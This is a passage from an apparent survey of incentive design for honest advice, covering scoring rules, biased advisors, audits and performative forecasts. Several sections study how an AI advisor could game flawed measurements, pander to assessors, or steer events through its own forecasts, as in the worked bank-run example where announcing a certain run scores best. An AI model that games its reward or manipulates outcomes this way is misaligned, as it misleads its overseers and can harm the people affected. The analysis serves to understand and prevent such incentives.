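Raising the advisor's pay makes the problem worse. If the company multiplies all payments by ten, the advisor's gain from recommending B rises from 0.14 to 1.4. *Beyond Self-Resolution* proves this more generally. A principal can outweigh an advisor's fixed outside interest in a decision by raising the stakes. This doesn't work when the advisor's control over the measurement is worth more to it than the reward for honesty, because the value of that control and the reward both grow in proportion to the stakes.

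Small measurement errors do limited damage. If the measured utility of every action the advisor could recommend is within 0.05 of the true utility, the action that measures best is at most 0.10 worse than the best one. But it is hard to keep the error that small for every action. An advisor who searches thousands of plans for the one that measures best tends to find the plans whose value the measurement exaggerates most. Training a language model on measured outcomes is a search of this kind, so it has the same tendency.

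*Beyond Self-Resolution* distinguishes two ways an advisor can profit from a faulty measurement. It can persuade the assessor or pander to the assessor. Suppose a project is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the advisor earns 1 if its call matches the result the assessor records. If calling "success" persuades the assessor to record success 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, that call earns 0.05 more than calling "failure". If the assessor records success 55 per cent of the time whatever the advisor says, the advisor gains 0.10 by pandering, since "success" matches the record 55 per cent of the time and "failure" 45 per cent.

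*Beyond Self-Resolution* shows that honest advice remains best if its advantage under an agreed standard exceeds 2Lε. Here L is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payments, and ε is the most that the actual assessment can shift the probability of any recorded result away from that standard. The pandering example reaches this bound exactly, so no smaller margin is safe in every case.

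Random audits can reduce the error. If the company pays for an accurate valuation with probability p and otherwise uses the managers' rating, B's average measurement is 0.8 − 0.5p, which is below A's 0.6 only when p is greater than 0.4. Auditing 30 per cent of projects would still leave B at 0.65, so the company would pay for the audits and receive the same bad recommendation. The advisor must also be unable to predict or influence which projects the company audits, or it will recommend B only when an audit is unlikely.

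The company could instead keep the advisor's report away from the people who rate the result. Comparing ratings made with and without the report can reveal that it still influences them, but when there are many possible reports and ratings, no practical number of comparisons can rule this out. *Beyond Self-Resolution* suggests using differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to the rating so that changing the report can change the probability of any rating only by a limited factor. This guarantees a limit on the report's influence, but the randomness also makes the rating less informative.

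### Losses and attitudes to risk

Under the rule my − m²/2, the advisor pays for its shares even if the project fails. An advisor that predicts 0.6 owes 0.18 when the utility is zero. Limited liability, which means the advisor can't lose more than it has, removes this penalty if the advisor has no money.

If the company forgives the advisor's debts, it encourages the advisor to gamble. Suppose the safe action yields a utility of 0.6 for certain and the gamble yields 0 or 1 with equal chances. The advisor can still earn at most 0.18 by recommending the safe action. If it recommends the gamble and predicts a utility of 1, it collects 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when the gamble succeeds and owes nothing when it fails, which averages 0.25. The advisor therefore recommends the gamble, which is worse because its expected utility is only 0.5, and falsely predicts a utility of 1.

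The company can prevent this by paying a fixed fee in advance that covers the largest possible debt. With utilities between 0 and 1, the fee is 0.5, and the company can shrink the fee and all the other payments together because even small shares provide the right incentive. No fixed fee is large enough if the company's losses have no limit. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a plain share of the utility can't be used under limited liability when the utility can be negative. An advisor who learns that every project will lose money would want to withdraw from the contract, unless the company can always decline every project and end up with zero.

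An advisor that dislikes risk makes the opposite mistake. Suppose its satisfaction is the square root of the money it receives. Given one plain share, it prefers a guaranteed 0.5, which it values at about 0.71, to a 0.6 chance of 1, which it values at 0.6. According to Liu and Saona, Fang and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that a principal who knows the advisor's utility function can correct a score by applying the inverse of that function. Here the company would pay the square of the share's value. The advisor's satisfaction would then equal the share's value, so the advisor would recommend the 0.6 chance.

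### Several advisors and the ban on short-selling

A trader who thinks a company is overvalued can sell its shares short and profit if the price falls, which gives traders a reason to uncover bad news. An advisor can't have the same opportunity, because it also influences what the company does. An advisor that is short half a share loses 0.30 if the company takes an action worth 0.6 but only 0.20 if it takes one worth 0.4, so it recommends the worse action.

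Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this restriction applies to any group of advisors if the method must work whatever the advisors know. When the others report honestly, each advisor's payment must follow a proper decision scoring rule, so no advisor can profit from the project's failure. A pessimistic advisor can buy fewer shares, or none, but can't hold a negative number of shares.

A second consequence is that the company can't pay advisors according to how much they change its mind. Suppose the company expects 0.6 from action A. One advisor discovers that A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.6, while another discovers nothing. Each honestly recommends an action worth 0.6, so a given rule must pay them the same on average, although only the first saved the company from a mistake. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each advisor's number of shares or fixed fee in advance, based on what the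 company would pay for the advisor's information before knowing what it is.

### Paying for research

A tiny share is enough to make an advisor honest about what it knows, but it may not be enough to make the advisor do research to learn more. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a company that doesn't know what research is possible or how much it would cost the advisor. They define the company's regret as the difference between its result and the best it could have achieved by choosing the research itself and paying only what that research costs. They then look for the contract that minimizes the largest possible regret.

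Suppose research would raise the expected profit by $100,000 and the advisor receives a share α of the increase. There are two bad cases for the company:

- The research costs nothing. The company could have kept the whole $100,000 but gives away $100,000 × α.
- The research costs slightly more than the advisor's share. The advisor doesn't do it, and the company misses a net gain of almost $100,000 × (1 − α).

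The regret can approach $90,000 with a share of 10 per cent, because of the second case, and can reach $90,000 with a share of 90 per cent, because of the first. A share of 50 per cent limits the regret to $50,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other contract has as low a limit, even if it also rewards predictions.

With n advisors, the best contract gives each 1/(n + 1) of the increase, and the regret can reach n/(n + 1) of the information's value. Three advisors would each receive a quarter, leaving the company with a quarter. Even this limit on regret assumes the advisors coordinate well. If the research is useful only when all of them take part, each may do nothing because it expects the others to do nothing.

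A company that knows more about the available research can write a better contract. If two advisors have access to the same research at the same cost, and every piece of research is either indispensable or redundant, the best contract gives one advisor 40 per cent and the other 20 per cent. This limits the regret to 60 per cent of the information's value, compared with two thirds when each advisor gets one third. The larger share pays for research that one person can do alone, and the company saves money on the second advisor. If the company knows that information is cheap, it can also offer much less. A result by Chassang, which Oesterheld and Conitzer extend to several advisors, implies that when the best research costs at most 1 per cent of its value, a company that gives a single advisor a 10 per cent share keeps at least 81 per cent of that value.

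The price schedule that rewards predictions can also encourage irrelevant research over relevant research. Suppose that A is worth either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chances, and B is worth 0.3. The company will choose A in either case, so learning A's exact value doesn't help it decide. But under the rule my − m²/2, this research raises the advisor's expected payment from 0.18 to 0.20, while research that reveals an improved option worth 0.62 would raise it only to about 0.19. With a fixed share, the advisor earns nothing extra for the first kind of research and a little for the second. Oesterheld and Conitzer report an earlier result that fixed shares are the only payments that reliably produce the best recommendation without ever favouring irrelevant research over relevant research. The company therefore has to choose between getting a prediction it can trust and getting research that helps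 it decide.

Some of these problems are smaller for an AI system. A developer who gives a system a training reward doesn't give up any profit, and the reward can be negative without putting anyone in debt. But the developer still has to measure the result correctly.

### Scoring advice against an outcome it cannot change

In 2026, *Beyond Self-Resolution* proposed a different way to judge a recommendation. The principal chooses an outcome that the advice can't affect and writes down how valuable each action would be for each way that outcome could turn out. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays the advisor the value listed for the recommended action, whether or not the principal followed the recommendation.

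A farmer choosing a crop could reward an advisor with the value of the recommended crop, worked out from the year's rainfall. Suppose a drought-resistant crop is worth 0.5 in any year, while an ordinary crop is worth 0.9 in a wet year and 0.1 in a dry one. If the advisor thinks the chance of a dry year is 0.6, the ordinary crop is worth 0.42 on average and the resistant crop 0.5, so the advisor recommends the resistant crop. If the farmer ignores the advice and the year is dry, the advisor still receives 0.5, because the farmer can work out what the recommended crop would have been worth.

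Paying the advisor by an ordinary strictly proper score for rainfall would also give it a reason to report its full forecast truthfully. The farmer would then avoid the limit on what a payment can reward and never have to plant the worse crop at random.

The method depends on the table of values being accurate. If the resistant crop is actually worth only 0.3, the advisor will still recommend it, because the payment is based on the 0.5 in the table, not on the harvest. The advisor also loses the incentive that a share of the harvest would give it to help the crop grow well.

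The most serious restriction, which *Beyond Self-Resolution* states, is that the advice must not affect the outcome. The minister therefore can't use unemployment to score advice on the tax cut. A principal can sometimes get around this by observing the result of every option, for example by running two finished programs on the same hidden tests before choosing one.

The guarantee also assumes that the advisor has no interest of its own in the decision. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) drops this assumption but keeps the farmer's arrangement, in which a single uncertain quantity determines the value of every action.

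## An advisor that already has a stake in the decision

A stock analyst may work for a bank that earns fees from the companies the analyst covers. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes such an analyst as being under pressure to get clients to buy the stock, but also rewarded for accuracy through pay and reputation. The schemes so far assumed an advisor that wants only its reward, whereas this analyst also wants clients to make a particular decision.

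### Accuracy pay on top of a bias

The advisor in the cheap-talk model sees the right decision ω and loses (a − ω − b)² when the principal chooses a. Penalizing inaccuracy adds a loss of λ(r − ω)², where r is the advisor's report and λ is the weight of accuracy relative to the advisor's interest in the decision. The principal can decide before learning ω, but must learn it eventually to apply the penalty.

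Suppose the principal believes the report and sets a = r. If the advisor overstates ω by d, it loses (d − b)² + λd². This is smallest when d − b + λd = 0, which gives

d = b/(1 + λ).

With b = 1 and λ = 4, the advisor overstates by 0.2, so the decision is 0.2 too high instead of 1 too high. A larger λ shrinks the exaggeration, but no finite λ eliminates it, because the advisor gains much more from a small exaggeration than it loses. With λ = 4, an advisor that overstates by 0.01 loses 0.0004 on accuracy and gains about 0.02 from the decision.

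A principal who knows b and λ can correct the report. If the principal subtracts c, the advisor's best overstatement becomes (b + c)/(1 + λ). Subtracting 0.2 leads the advisor to overstate by 0.24, and subtracting 0.24 leads it to overstate by 0.248. The overstatements approach 0.25, where the advisor adds exactly what the principal subtracts. In general, the two amounts are equal at b/λ. Without an accuracy penalty, the overstatement grows without limit, as it did for the project manager.

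The principal now makes the right decision, and the advisor gains nothing by exaggerating. It loses 1 through the decision and 0.25 through the penalty, whereas it would lose only 1 if it were honest and the principal believed it. But it can't do better by telling the truth, because the principal would still subtract 0.25 and the decision would be too low.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, found this kind of equilibrium in a model where the advisor has a reason to avoid lying, such as legal penalties, the effort of faking evidence or a dislike of lying. Kartik notes that paying for accuracy discourages lying in the same way. The exaggeration is a constant b/λ when the scale has no top or bottom. When the scale has a bottom but no top, Kartik and colleagues calculate that the advisor tells the truth if the true value is at the very bottom, and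 that the exaggeration rises towards b/λ as the true value increases.

The correction is only as accurate as the principal's estimate of the bias. If the principal thinks b is 1 but it is 1.5, the principal subtracts 0.25 while the advisor adds 0.35, and the decision is 0.1 too high. The error equals the principal's mistake about the bias divided by 1 + λ, so accuracy pay also reduces the effect of misjudging the advisor.

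Suppose instead that a fraction α of an analyst's clients believe every report, the rest decode it, and the analyst cares about the average response. The same calculation gives an exaggeration of b/(λ + α). Without accuracy pay, this is b/α, the result that Kartik and colleagues derive. If one client in ten is naive, the analyst then exaggerates by ten times its bias and gets exactly the average response it wants by misleading the naive clients. With λ = 4, the exaggeration falls to about 0.24 times the bias.

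Kartik and colleagues point to naive investors to explain why regulators might force banks to separate research from investment banking. If every client corrected for the bias in a bank's reports, the bias would only make the research less credible, so the bank would gain by separating the two businesses voluntarily. But a bank that profits from naive clients might keep them together.

### When the scale has a top

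The project manager can't ask for more than the largest possible budget, so a manager who needs 0.99 of it has little room to exaggerate. Kartik proves that when claims have an upper limit, no equilibrium in which claims rise with the true need can reveal every need. Managers with low or moderate needs exaggerate, but the principal can infer their true needs from their claims. Managers who need close to the maximum all claim the maximum, so the principal can't tell them apart. Probability forecasts have the same problem because they can't exceed 1.

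The loss can be small. For the manager with a bias of 0.1, Kartik's formulas with λ = 4 give an exaggeration of about 0.025 over most of the scale. Only managers who need more than about 0.96 claim the maximum, and they all receive 0.98. With λ = 0.25, managers who need more than about 0.62 claim the maximum. The principal's average squared error is about 0.000005 with λ = 4 and 0.0045 with λ = 0.25, compared with 0.031 when exaggeration carries no penalty.

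The principal could also let the manager set the budget. The manager would always choose 0.1 too much, for a squared error of 0.01. That error is smaller than under advice without accuracy pay, a comparison Kartik credits to Dessein (2002), but larger than under advice with even the weaker accuracy pay. Kartik proves that advice is better than handing over the decision whenever λ is at least 1/4 and the bias is below 3/16. These figures exclude the cost of the payments.

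### A share of the result on top of a bias

Suppose a supplier offers an advisor a commission of 1 for recommending a contract that will cost the company 10. If the advisor also has a share in the company's result, that share must exceed 10 per cent for the advisor's loss to outweigh the commission. If the contract would cost the company only 2, the share must exceed 50 per cent. A given share therefore deters only recommendations that would cost the company more than a certain amount. With a share of 20 per cent and a commission of 1, that amount is 5.

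A share is less effective when the decision can vary by small amounts. If the project manager bears the principal's loss with weight λ, its total loss is

(a − ω − b)² + λ(a − ω)² = (1 + λ)(a − ω − b/(1 + λ))² + a constant.

This is the original cheap-talk problem with a smaller bias, b/(1 + λ). The share means the manager loses from a bad decision, but a false report that doesn't change the decision still carries no penalty. The manager can therefore convey only a limited number of distinct messages. With b = 0.1, a weight of λ = 0.25 raises the limit from two to three, and λ = 4 raises it to five.

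| Weight λ on the reward | Average squared error with accuracy pay | Average squared error with a share of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 0.0045 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.000005 | 0.0065 |

A ten per cent share of a large project can easily have a weight of 4, meaning that it matters four times as much to the manager as its own preference for a bigger budget. But accuracy pay works far better at the same weight, provided the principal can later observe the true need regardless of the budget it chose. When the quantity to be predicted depends on the decision, the principal can't score the report this way, and a share may be the only option.

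### Paying the advisor for what it gives up

A principal who knows what the advisor stands to gain can cancel that gain instead of outweighing it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* calls the payment that does this a compensation rule:

C(p, x) = S(p, x) − B(d, x).

The advisor reports a forecast p, and the principal then takes decision d, which gives the advisor a benefit B. The principal pays the advisor C = S − B, where S is any proper score of p against the outcome x. The advisor's payment and benefit then add up to S, so an honest forecast gives it the highest expected total. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form.

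In Boutilier's example, a mayor must hold a ceremony either in the park or in a banquet hall. She asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster gets a small kickback if she rents the hall. Suppose she rents it when the forecast is at least 0.5, the kickback is worth 0.1, and the forecaster's score is 1 − (r − x)², where r is the forecast and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.4 loses only 0.01 in expected score by reporting 0.5 and gains 0.1 from the kickback. The forecaster will lie in this way whenever they believe the chance is between about 0.18 and 0.5.

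The mayor can deduct 0.1 from the score whenever she rents the hall, or add 0.1 whenever she chooses the park. Either change removes the reason to lie, but with the deduction, a forecaster that expects her to rent the hall anyway may prefer to keep the kickback and give no forecast. To prevent this whatever the forecaster expects, the mayor must ensure that honest advice leaves it at least as well off as its favourite decision would. The compensation can then be as large as the difference between what the forecaster gains from its most and least favoured decisions. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing advisors who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the principal's.

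The mayor doesn't need to announce her threshold of 0.5. She can promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from her decision, as long as the forecaster can check afterwards what she decided. If she instead used an ordinary score and kept the threshold secret, the forecaster would have less reason to lie but would still lie when it had a good guess of the threshold.

Knowing B is the harder requirement. A developer who trained an AI advisor partly to keep users on a website knows that part of its reward and could subtract it. If the bias arose by accident during training, the developer may not know what to subtract.

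Boutilier also shows that if the principal knows each of the advisor's possible benefits only to within a range of width δ, the advisor can gain at most 2δ by lying. This is because the principal might overestimate one benefit by δ and underestimate another by δ. If the principal always uses the same point in each range, such as the middle, the limit falls to δ.

Suppose the mayor knows only that the kickback is worth between 0.05 and 0.15, and deducts 0.10. At most 0.05 of the forecaster's interest remains. Since a lie of size d lowers its expected score by d², the forecaster will shift its report by at most √0.05, or about 0.22. Multiplying the score by 25 reduces this limit to about 0.045.

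The mayor loses less than these numbers suggest, because a false report changes her decision only if it crosses her threshold, and when the true chance is near the threshold, the wrong venue costs her little. If it costs her $1,000 for every 0.1 between the true chance and the threshold, she loses at most about $2,240 with the original score and $450 with the larger one. Boutilier's bound has the same form. It also implies that a principal should penalize lies most heavily near the thresholds where a wrong decision would cost the most.

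### Several advisors with outside interests

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes study a principal who doesn't know its advisors' interests. In their example, a city asks 20 experts for the chance of an extreme weather event in the next five years. It will invest $30 million in flood barriers plus $100 million times the average forecast, and it has $5 million to pay the experts. Some experts have ties to construction companies and want more investment, while others own land that the barriers would devalue.

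Each expert is paid a quadratic score. An expert who reports a 0.9 chance receives about $125,000 if the event happens and $50,000 if it doesn't. Suppose a construction company also pays one expert $1,000 for every extra million the city invests. This expert does best by overstating the chance by 0.06. Doing so lowers its expected score payment by $150, but it raises the city's investment by $300,000, which earns the expert $300 from the company.

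Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no combination of a decision rule and strictly proper payments can prevent this with a finite budget, unless the decision ignores the experts. As with b/(1 + λ), which stayed above zero, the reason is that a small lie changes the decision in proportion to its size but barely reduces accuracy. The theorem also covers random decisions, since the "investment" can be the probability of building a barrier. Boutilier had suggested that a principal who knows the advisor's interest only roughly could get truthful forecasts by choosing at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with the forecast. The theorem counts against this suggestion when the remaining interest is unknown.

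If the city follows the average of n forecasts, the largest possible distortion is roughly proportional to

(total outside interest ÷ budget) × (slope² ÷ n),

where the slope is how strongly the investment responds to the average forecast. The slope counts twice because a more responsive decision gives experts more reason to lie and also makes each lie do more damage. Adding experts helps only if they don't bring interests of their own. If all 20 experts had the same $1,000 interest, the city would overinvest by $6 million, and 40 such experts sharing the same budget would produce the same error.

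When a decision responds to forecasts only within a certain range, Wüthrich and colleagues concentrate the payments in that range, which comes close to the best any mechanism can achieve. The worst-case error is much larger for decisions with a sharp threshold. If the city builds a whole barrier when the average forecast exceeds some level and nothing otherwise, that error is at least a sixteenth of the full investment, however large the budget and however small the outside interests.

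Bribes are easier to prevent than interests the experts already have, because the city only has to make bribery unprofitable. In the model, a construction company promises experts a percentage of the total investment. It therefore pays them for the $30 million the city would have spent anyway, but gains only from the increase. With the city's $5 million budget, a company that earns 10 cents or less on each dollar invested has no reason to offer a bribe, and the experts report honestly. This result depends on the form of the bribe, since a company that paid only for the increase would avoid most of the cost.

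### Asking for a forecast without changing the choice

Rewarding an advisor for the beliefs it reports can also give it a stake it didn't have before. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) considers someone who chooses an action and then reports a belief about it, such as a broker who picks a portfolio and then tells the client how likely it is to reach a target.

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question followed by a question about confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, three answers seem equally likely and the fourth is certainly wrong. Someone who picks a plausible answer and honestly reports a confidence of 1/3 expects 0.33 points for the answer and 0.56 from the quadratic score, or 0.89 in total. Someone who deliberately picks the answer they know is wrong and reports no confidence in it gets nothing for the answer but 1 point from the quadratic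 score.

Pęski and Stewart show that a principal can always avoid this distortion by asking what payoff the person expects from the choice. The person answers with a number m between 0 and 1, and the principal then draws another number in that range at random. If the draw is higher than m, the person wins a prize with probability equal to the draw. Otherwise, the person wins with probability y, the payoff from the original choice on a scale from 0 to 1. If every draw is equally likely, the chance of winning is ym − m²/2 + 1/2. Apart from the constant, this is the price schedule for shares in a project, so it rewards a good choice as well as an accurate forecast.

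The principal cannot use payments to get honest answers to many natural questions. On an exam with several questions, for example, the principal can pay for an honest estimate of the expected score, but not of the chance that the score exceeds a pass mark. A researcher who wants to measure confidence may therefore do better to ask how much the person expects to lose compared with the best possible choice. The principal could avoid the restriction by asking for the person's complete beliefs and choosing at random whether to base payment on those beliefs or on the choice, but this takes much longer when there are many possible outcomes.

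A payment that doesn't distort an advisor's choice can still leave that choice biased. If a broker earns commission and is also paid based on the broker's own expected payoff, the commission still influences the broker's choice. The client could change that choice by applying the same formula to the client's return, with payments large enough to outweigh the commission.

### What removing the bias means

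In all these schemes the advisor still has a decision it prefers, so removing the bias can only mean outweighing it, compensating for it or decoding it. To outweigh the bias, the principal needs to know only roughly how large it could be, but the advisor will keep distorting decisions that it can shift in small steps. Compensating for the bias can produce both an honest report and the right decision, if the principal knows exactly what the advisor gains. Decoding also requires knowing the bias, and the principal reaches the right decision from a report that is still false. That is enough if the principal is the only reader, but published advice can mislead anyone who takes it at face value.

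## Forecasts that change the event they forecast

In the schemes so far, a forecast affects the event through the decision of the principal who receives it, but a published forecast can affect the event through everyone who reads it. If a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to face a run, readers have a reason to withdraw their money before others do. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. A hospital's risk score is performative when a high score leads doctors to treat the patient.

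Let p be the announced chance of an event, and f(p) its actual chance once people have reacted to the forecast. A fixed point is a forecast that remains correct after it is announced, so f(p) = p. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses a theorem, proved by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani in 1954, that guarantees a fixed point whenever the forecast quantity has an upper and a lower limit and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. For a probability, f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, so an unbroken graph of f must meet the line y = p somewhere.

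A jump in how an event responds to its forecast can leave no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 0.5. If distancing always prevents the outbreak and nothing else does, a forecast above 0.5 makes the actual chance 0, and a forecast of 0.5 or below makes it 1. Harel argues that jumps are common in practice. For example, shoppers may treat $40 as a limit, so demand falls abruptly when the price rises from $39.99 to $40.

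Even when a fixed point exists, an advisor rewarded for accuracy may score higher by announcing a different forecast, because that forecast's influence on the event can make the event easier to predict.

### The bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the newspaper announces a chance p, the actual chance becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

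The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The scores in the table are new calculations that apply the quadratic rule to the function from Oesterheld and colleagues, who do not give scores for this example.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 |
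| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The advisor gets its best average score by announcing that a run is certain. The actual chance of a run is then 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946. The advisor receives 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't, so its score averages 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. The advisor has no stake in the bank, but it has a steering incentive, which it can act on through the forecast alone.

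Checking the forecasts against the results would reveal little, because about 95 out of a hundred such banks would suffer the run that the newspaper had called certain. If the newspaper had announced a probability of 0.1 each time, about ten banks would have suffered a run and the forecasts would have been exactly right.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is almost never true

Depositors react strongly to the newspaper, but a weak reaction is enough to make a false forecast pay. Suppose an event has a chance of 0.7, and an announcement moves that chance a fifth of the way towards the announced figure, so f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7). The only fixed point is 0.7, where the expected quadratic score is 0.58. If the advisor announces 0.7 + d instead, its expected score changes by

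0.16d − 1.2d².

The advisor gains 0.16d because the event becomes more predictable. For a small lie, this gain outweighs the penalty, as it did for the biased advisor rewarded for accuracy. The advisor does best with d ≈ 0.067, announcing about 0.767, and the actual chance becomes about 0.713.

The same reasoning applies to any smooth scoring rule. Let G again be the curve that shows an honest advisor's expected score at each belief. At the best-scoring forecast, unless that forecast is 0 or 1,

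error × curvature of G = influence × slope of G.

The error is p − f(p), and the influence is the slope of f, or how far the actual chance moves per unit change in the forecast. At a fixed point the error is zero, so the right-hand side must also be zero. Then either the forecast has no influence at that point or G is flat there, which under the quadratic rule happens only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a randomly generated smooth f, under mild conditions on the randomness, the probability that either condition holds at a fixed point is zero.

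The equation also implies that the error is at most the influence times the ratio of G's slope to its curvature. For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, this ratio is p − 0.5, so the error is never more than half the largest influence.

A forecast can have a small error and still be far from a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a function whose only fixed point is 0.8, but below that point the actual chance rises almost one for one with the forecast. With a slope of 0.97, announcing 0 leads to an actual chance of 0.024 and a quadratic score of about 0.95, compared with 0.68 at the fixed point. The advisor's forecast is nearly correct, but it makes the event very unlikely, whereas the only fully correct forecast would give it a chance of 0.8. In general, the distance to the fixed point can be as large as the error divided by one minus the influence, here 0.024/0.03 = 0.8.

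### Changing the score

With two outcomes, a principal that knows an upper limit on the advisor's influence can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a curve G whose curvature is much larger than its slope. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve proportional to e^(Kp), whose slope divided by its curvature is 1/K everywhere. If the influence is at most 0.2, K = 20 keeps the error at or below 0.01.

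The penalty for misreporting then varies greatly between forecasts. With K = 20, a misreport lowers the expected score 28 times as much when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. If the influence can be as high as 1, the same accuracy requires K = 100, and the ratio rises to about 17 million. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps the error this small has this defect, and that the ratio grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They warn that an AI system trained on such a score might predict much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3.

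The exponential rule still favours one fixed point over another. Its curve rises with p, so the newspaper's advisor would announce a figure near 0.9 and cause the run. If the principal reversed the curve, the advisor would announce a figure near 0.1. The principal therefore has to decide which outcome the score should reward, as it did with the asymmetric score for hiring.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the influence. The reason seems to be geometric. Forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. To keep the error small, this surface would have to bend in every direction much more than it slopes, which would force its contour lines into tiny loops. But the contours of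 a bowl widen away from its lowest point, so they can't stay tiny across the whole triangle.

### How large the errors were in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated advisors who knew exactly how people would react and chose the forecast with the best quadratic score. For two outcomes, they made f a straight line with a slope between 0 and 1 and varied the fixed point. Up to a slope of 0.5, the largest error was exactly half the slope, so a slope of 0.2 could produce an error of ten percentage points. Above 0.5, the largest error shrank again because almost any forecast was nearly self-fulfilling.

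They also generated 1,000 random linear reactions for five outcomes, and dropped 52 runs that took more than two minutes. The error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities, averaged 0.100, and the middle half of the runs fell between 0.042 and 0.138. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives an error of about 0.1. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.152 from the fixed point.

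The position of the fixed point predicted these errors better than the strength of the influence did. The simulations show that substantial errors can occur without specially constructed examples, but they don't measure how strongly people react to real forecasts. A real advisor would also have to learn how people react before it could exploit the reaction.

### Retraining until the forecast settles

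An advisor that ignores its own influence behaves differently. Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast p for many similar banks, records the fraction f(p) that suffer a run, and retrains its system on those records. The training treats f(p) as if the forecast had not affected it, so a strictly proper score is highest when the new forecast equals f(p). The newspaper publishes the new forecast and repeats the process.

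A newspaper that starts at 0.5 will next announce 0.476, then 0.446, and eventually settle at 0.1. One that starts at 0.7 will announce 0.718, then 0.738, and eventually settle at 0.9. Retraining can stop only at a fixed point, where the new forecast equals the old one. Perdomo and colleagues call this property performative stability. The influence near 0.1 is 0.4, so each round cuts a small deviation to 40 per cent of its size. Near 0.6 the influence is 1.225, so small deviations grow.

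Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable forecast. If drivers avoid a road so strongly that a forecast p makes the chance of congestion 1 − p, a system that starts at 0.7 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining converges under conditions that limit how strongly the model can influence its data. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey with the same main title as their paper, reports similar results for several models retrained at once, and for generative models trained partly on their own output if the share of that output is small enough.

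Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends convergence results for retraining to cases where predictions strongly influence outcomes. If the data contain a "stable signal", roughly a pattern that the model doesn't create, suitably regularized retraining converges to the direction of that signal. Regularization adds a penalty that keeps the model's parameters small. This result helps explain why feedback loops often settle down, but a model with the right direction can still give incorrect probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that adding such a penalty to a proper score makes the score improper, even when the forecast doesn't influence the event.

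Retraining removes the advisor's incentive to choose one fixed point over another, but the advisor can still end at a harmful one. At the fixed point of 0.9, the newspaper's forecasts are perfectly accurate and nine banks in ten suffer a run. Which fixed point the advisor reaches depends on where it started, and a reward for accuracy gives it no incentive to leave. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a principal could use such a system only for questions with a single, desirable fixed point, but this requires knowing something about f.

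The developer must also avoid bringing the steering incentive back. If it publishes forecasts from ten versions of the system and keeps the one with the best live score, it favours the version that forecasts a run as certain, because the scores include each version's influence on events. A prediction market is less prone to this problem when every trader is small, because no trader can move the published price far enough to profit from the reaction. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the market's forecast is then close to a fixed point.

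### Auditing the advisor

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers a principal who can investigate the advisor and fine it for misreporting. In Chan's model, the advisor's chance of being caught grows with the gap between its report and the event's probability before the announcement.

Adding fines to a strictly proper score reduces the lie but doesn't remove it unless the original chance is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1. A very small lie almost never leads to a fine, while the gain from steering is proportional to the size of the lie. For the event with an original chance of 0.7 and an influence of 0.2, an advisor paid −(r − x)², where r is the report and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, reports 0.767 without fines. It reports 0.725 if the expected fine equals the square of the lie, and 0.704 if the fine is ten times as large.

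Chan proposes to stop scoring the forecast. The principal pays a fixed salary but still imposes the fines, so the advisor gains nothing by making the event more predictable and avoids fines by reporting the original chance. This assumes that an auditor can tell how far the report was from that chance. An auditor who can reliably do this already knows much of what the principal wanted to learn. A fixed salary also gives the advisor no reason to improve its knowledge, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

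Another problem is that Chan counts a forecast as honest if it matches the event's chance before the announcement, even if the announcement changes that chance. In one version of the model, an extreme forecast makes an event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because newspapers report that victory is assured. If the original chance is 0.9, announcing 0.9 lowers it to about 0.64. The audited advisor still announces 0.9, which was correct before the announcement but is wrong afterwards. The salary removes the advisor's incentive to manipulate readers, but they still get a wrong forecast.

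### Forecasts for each possible response

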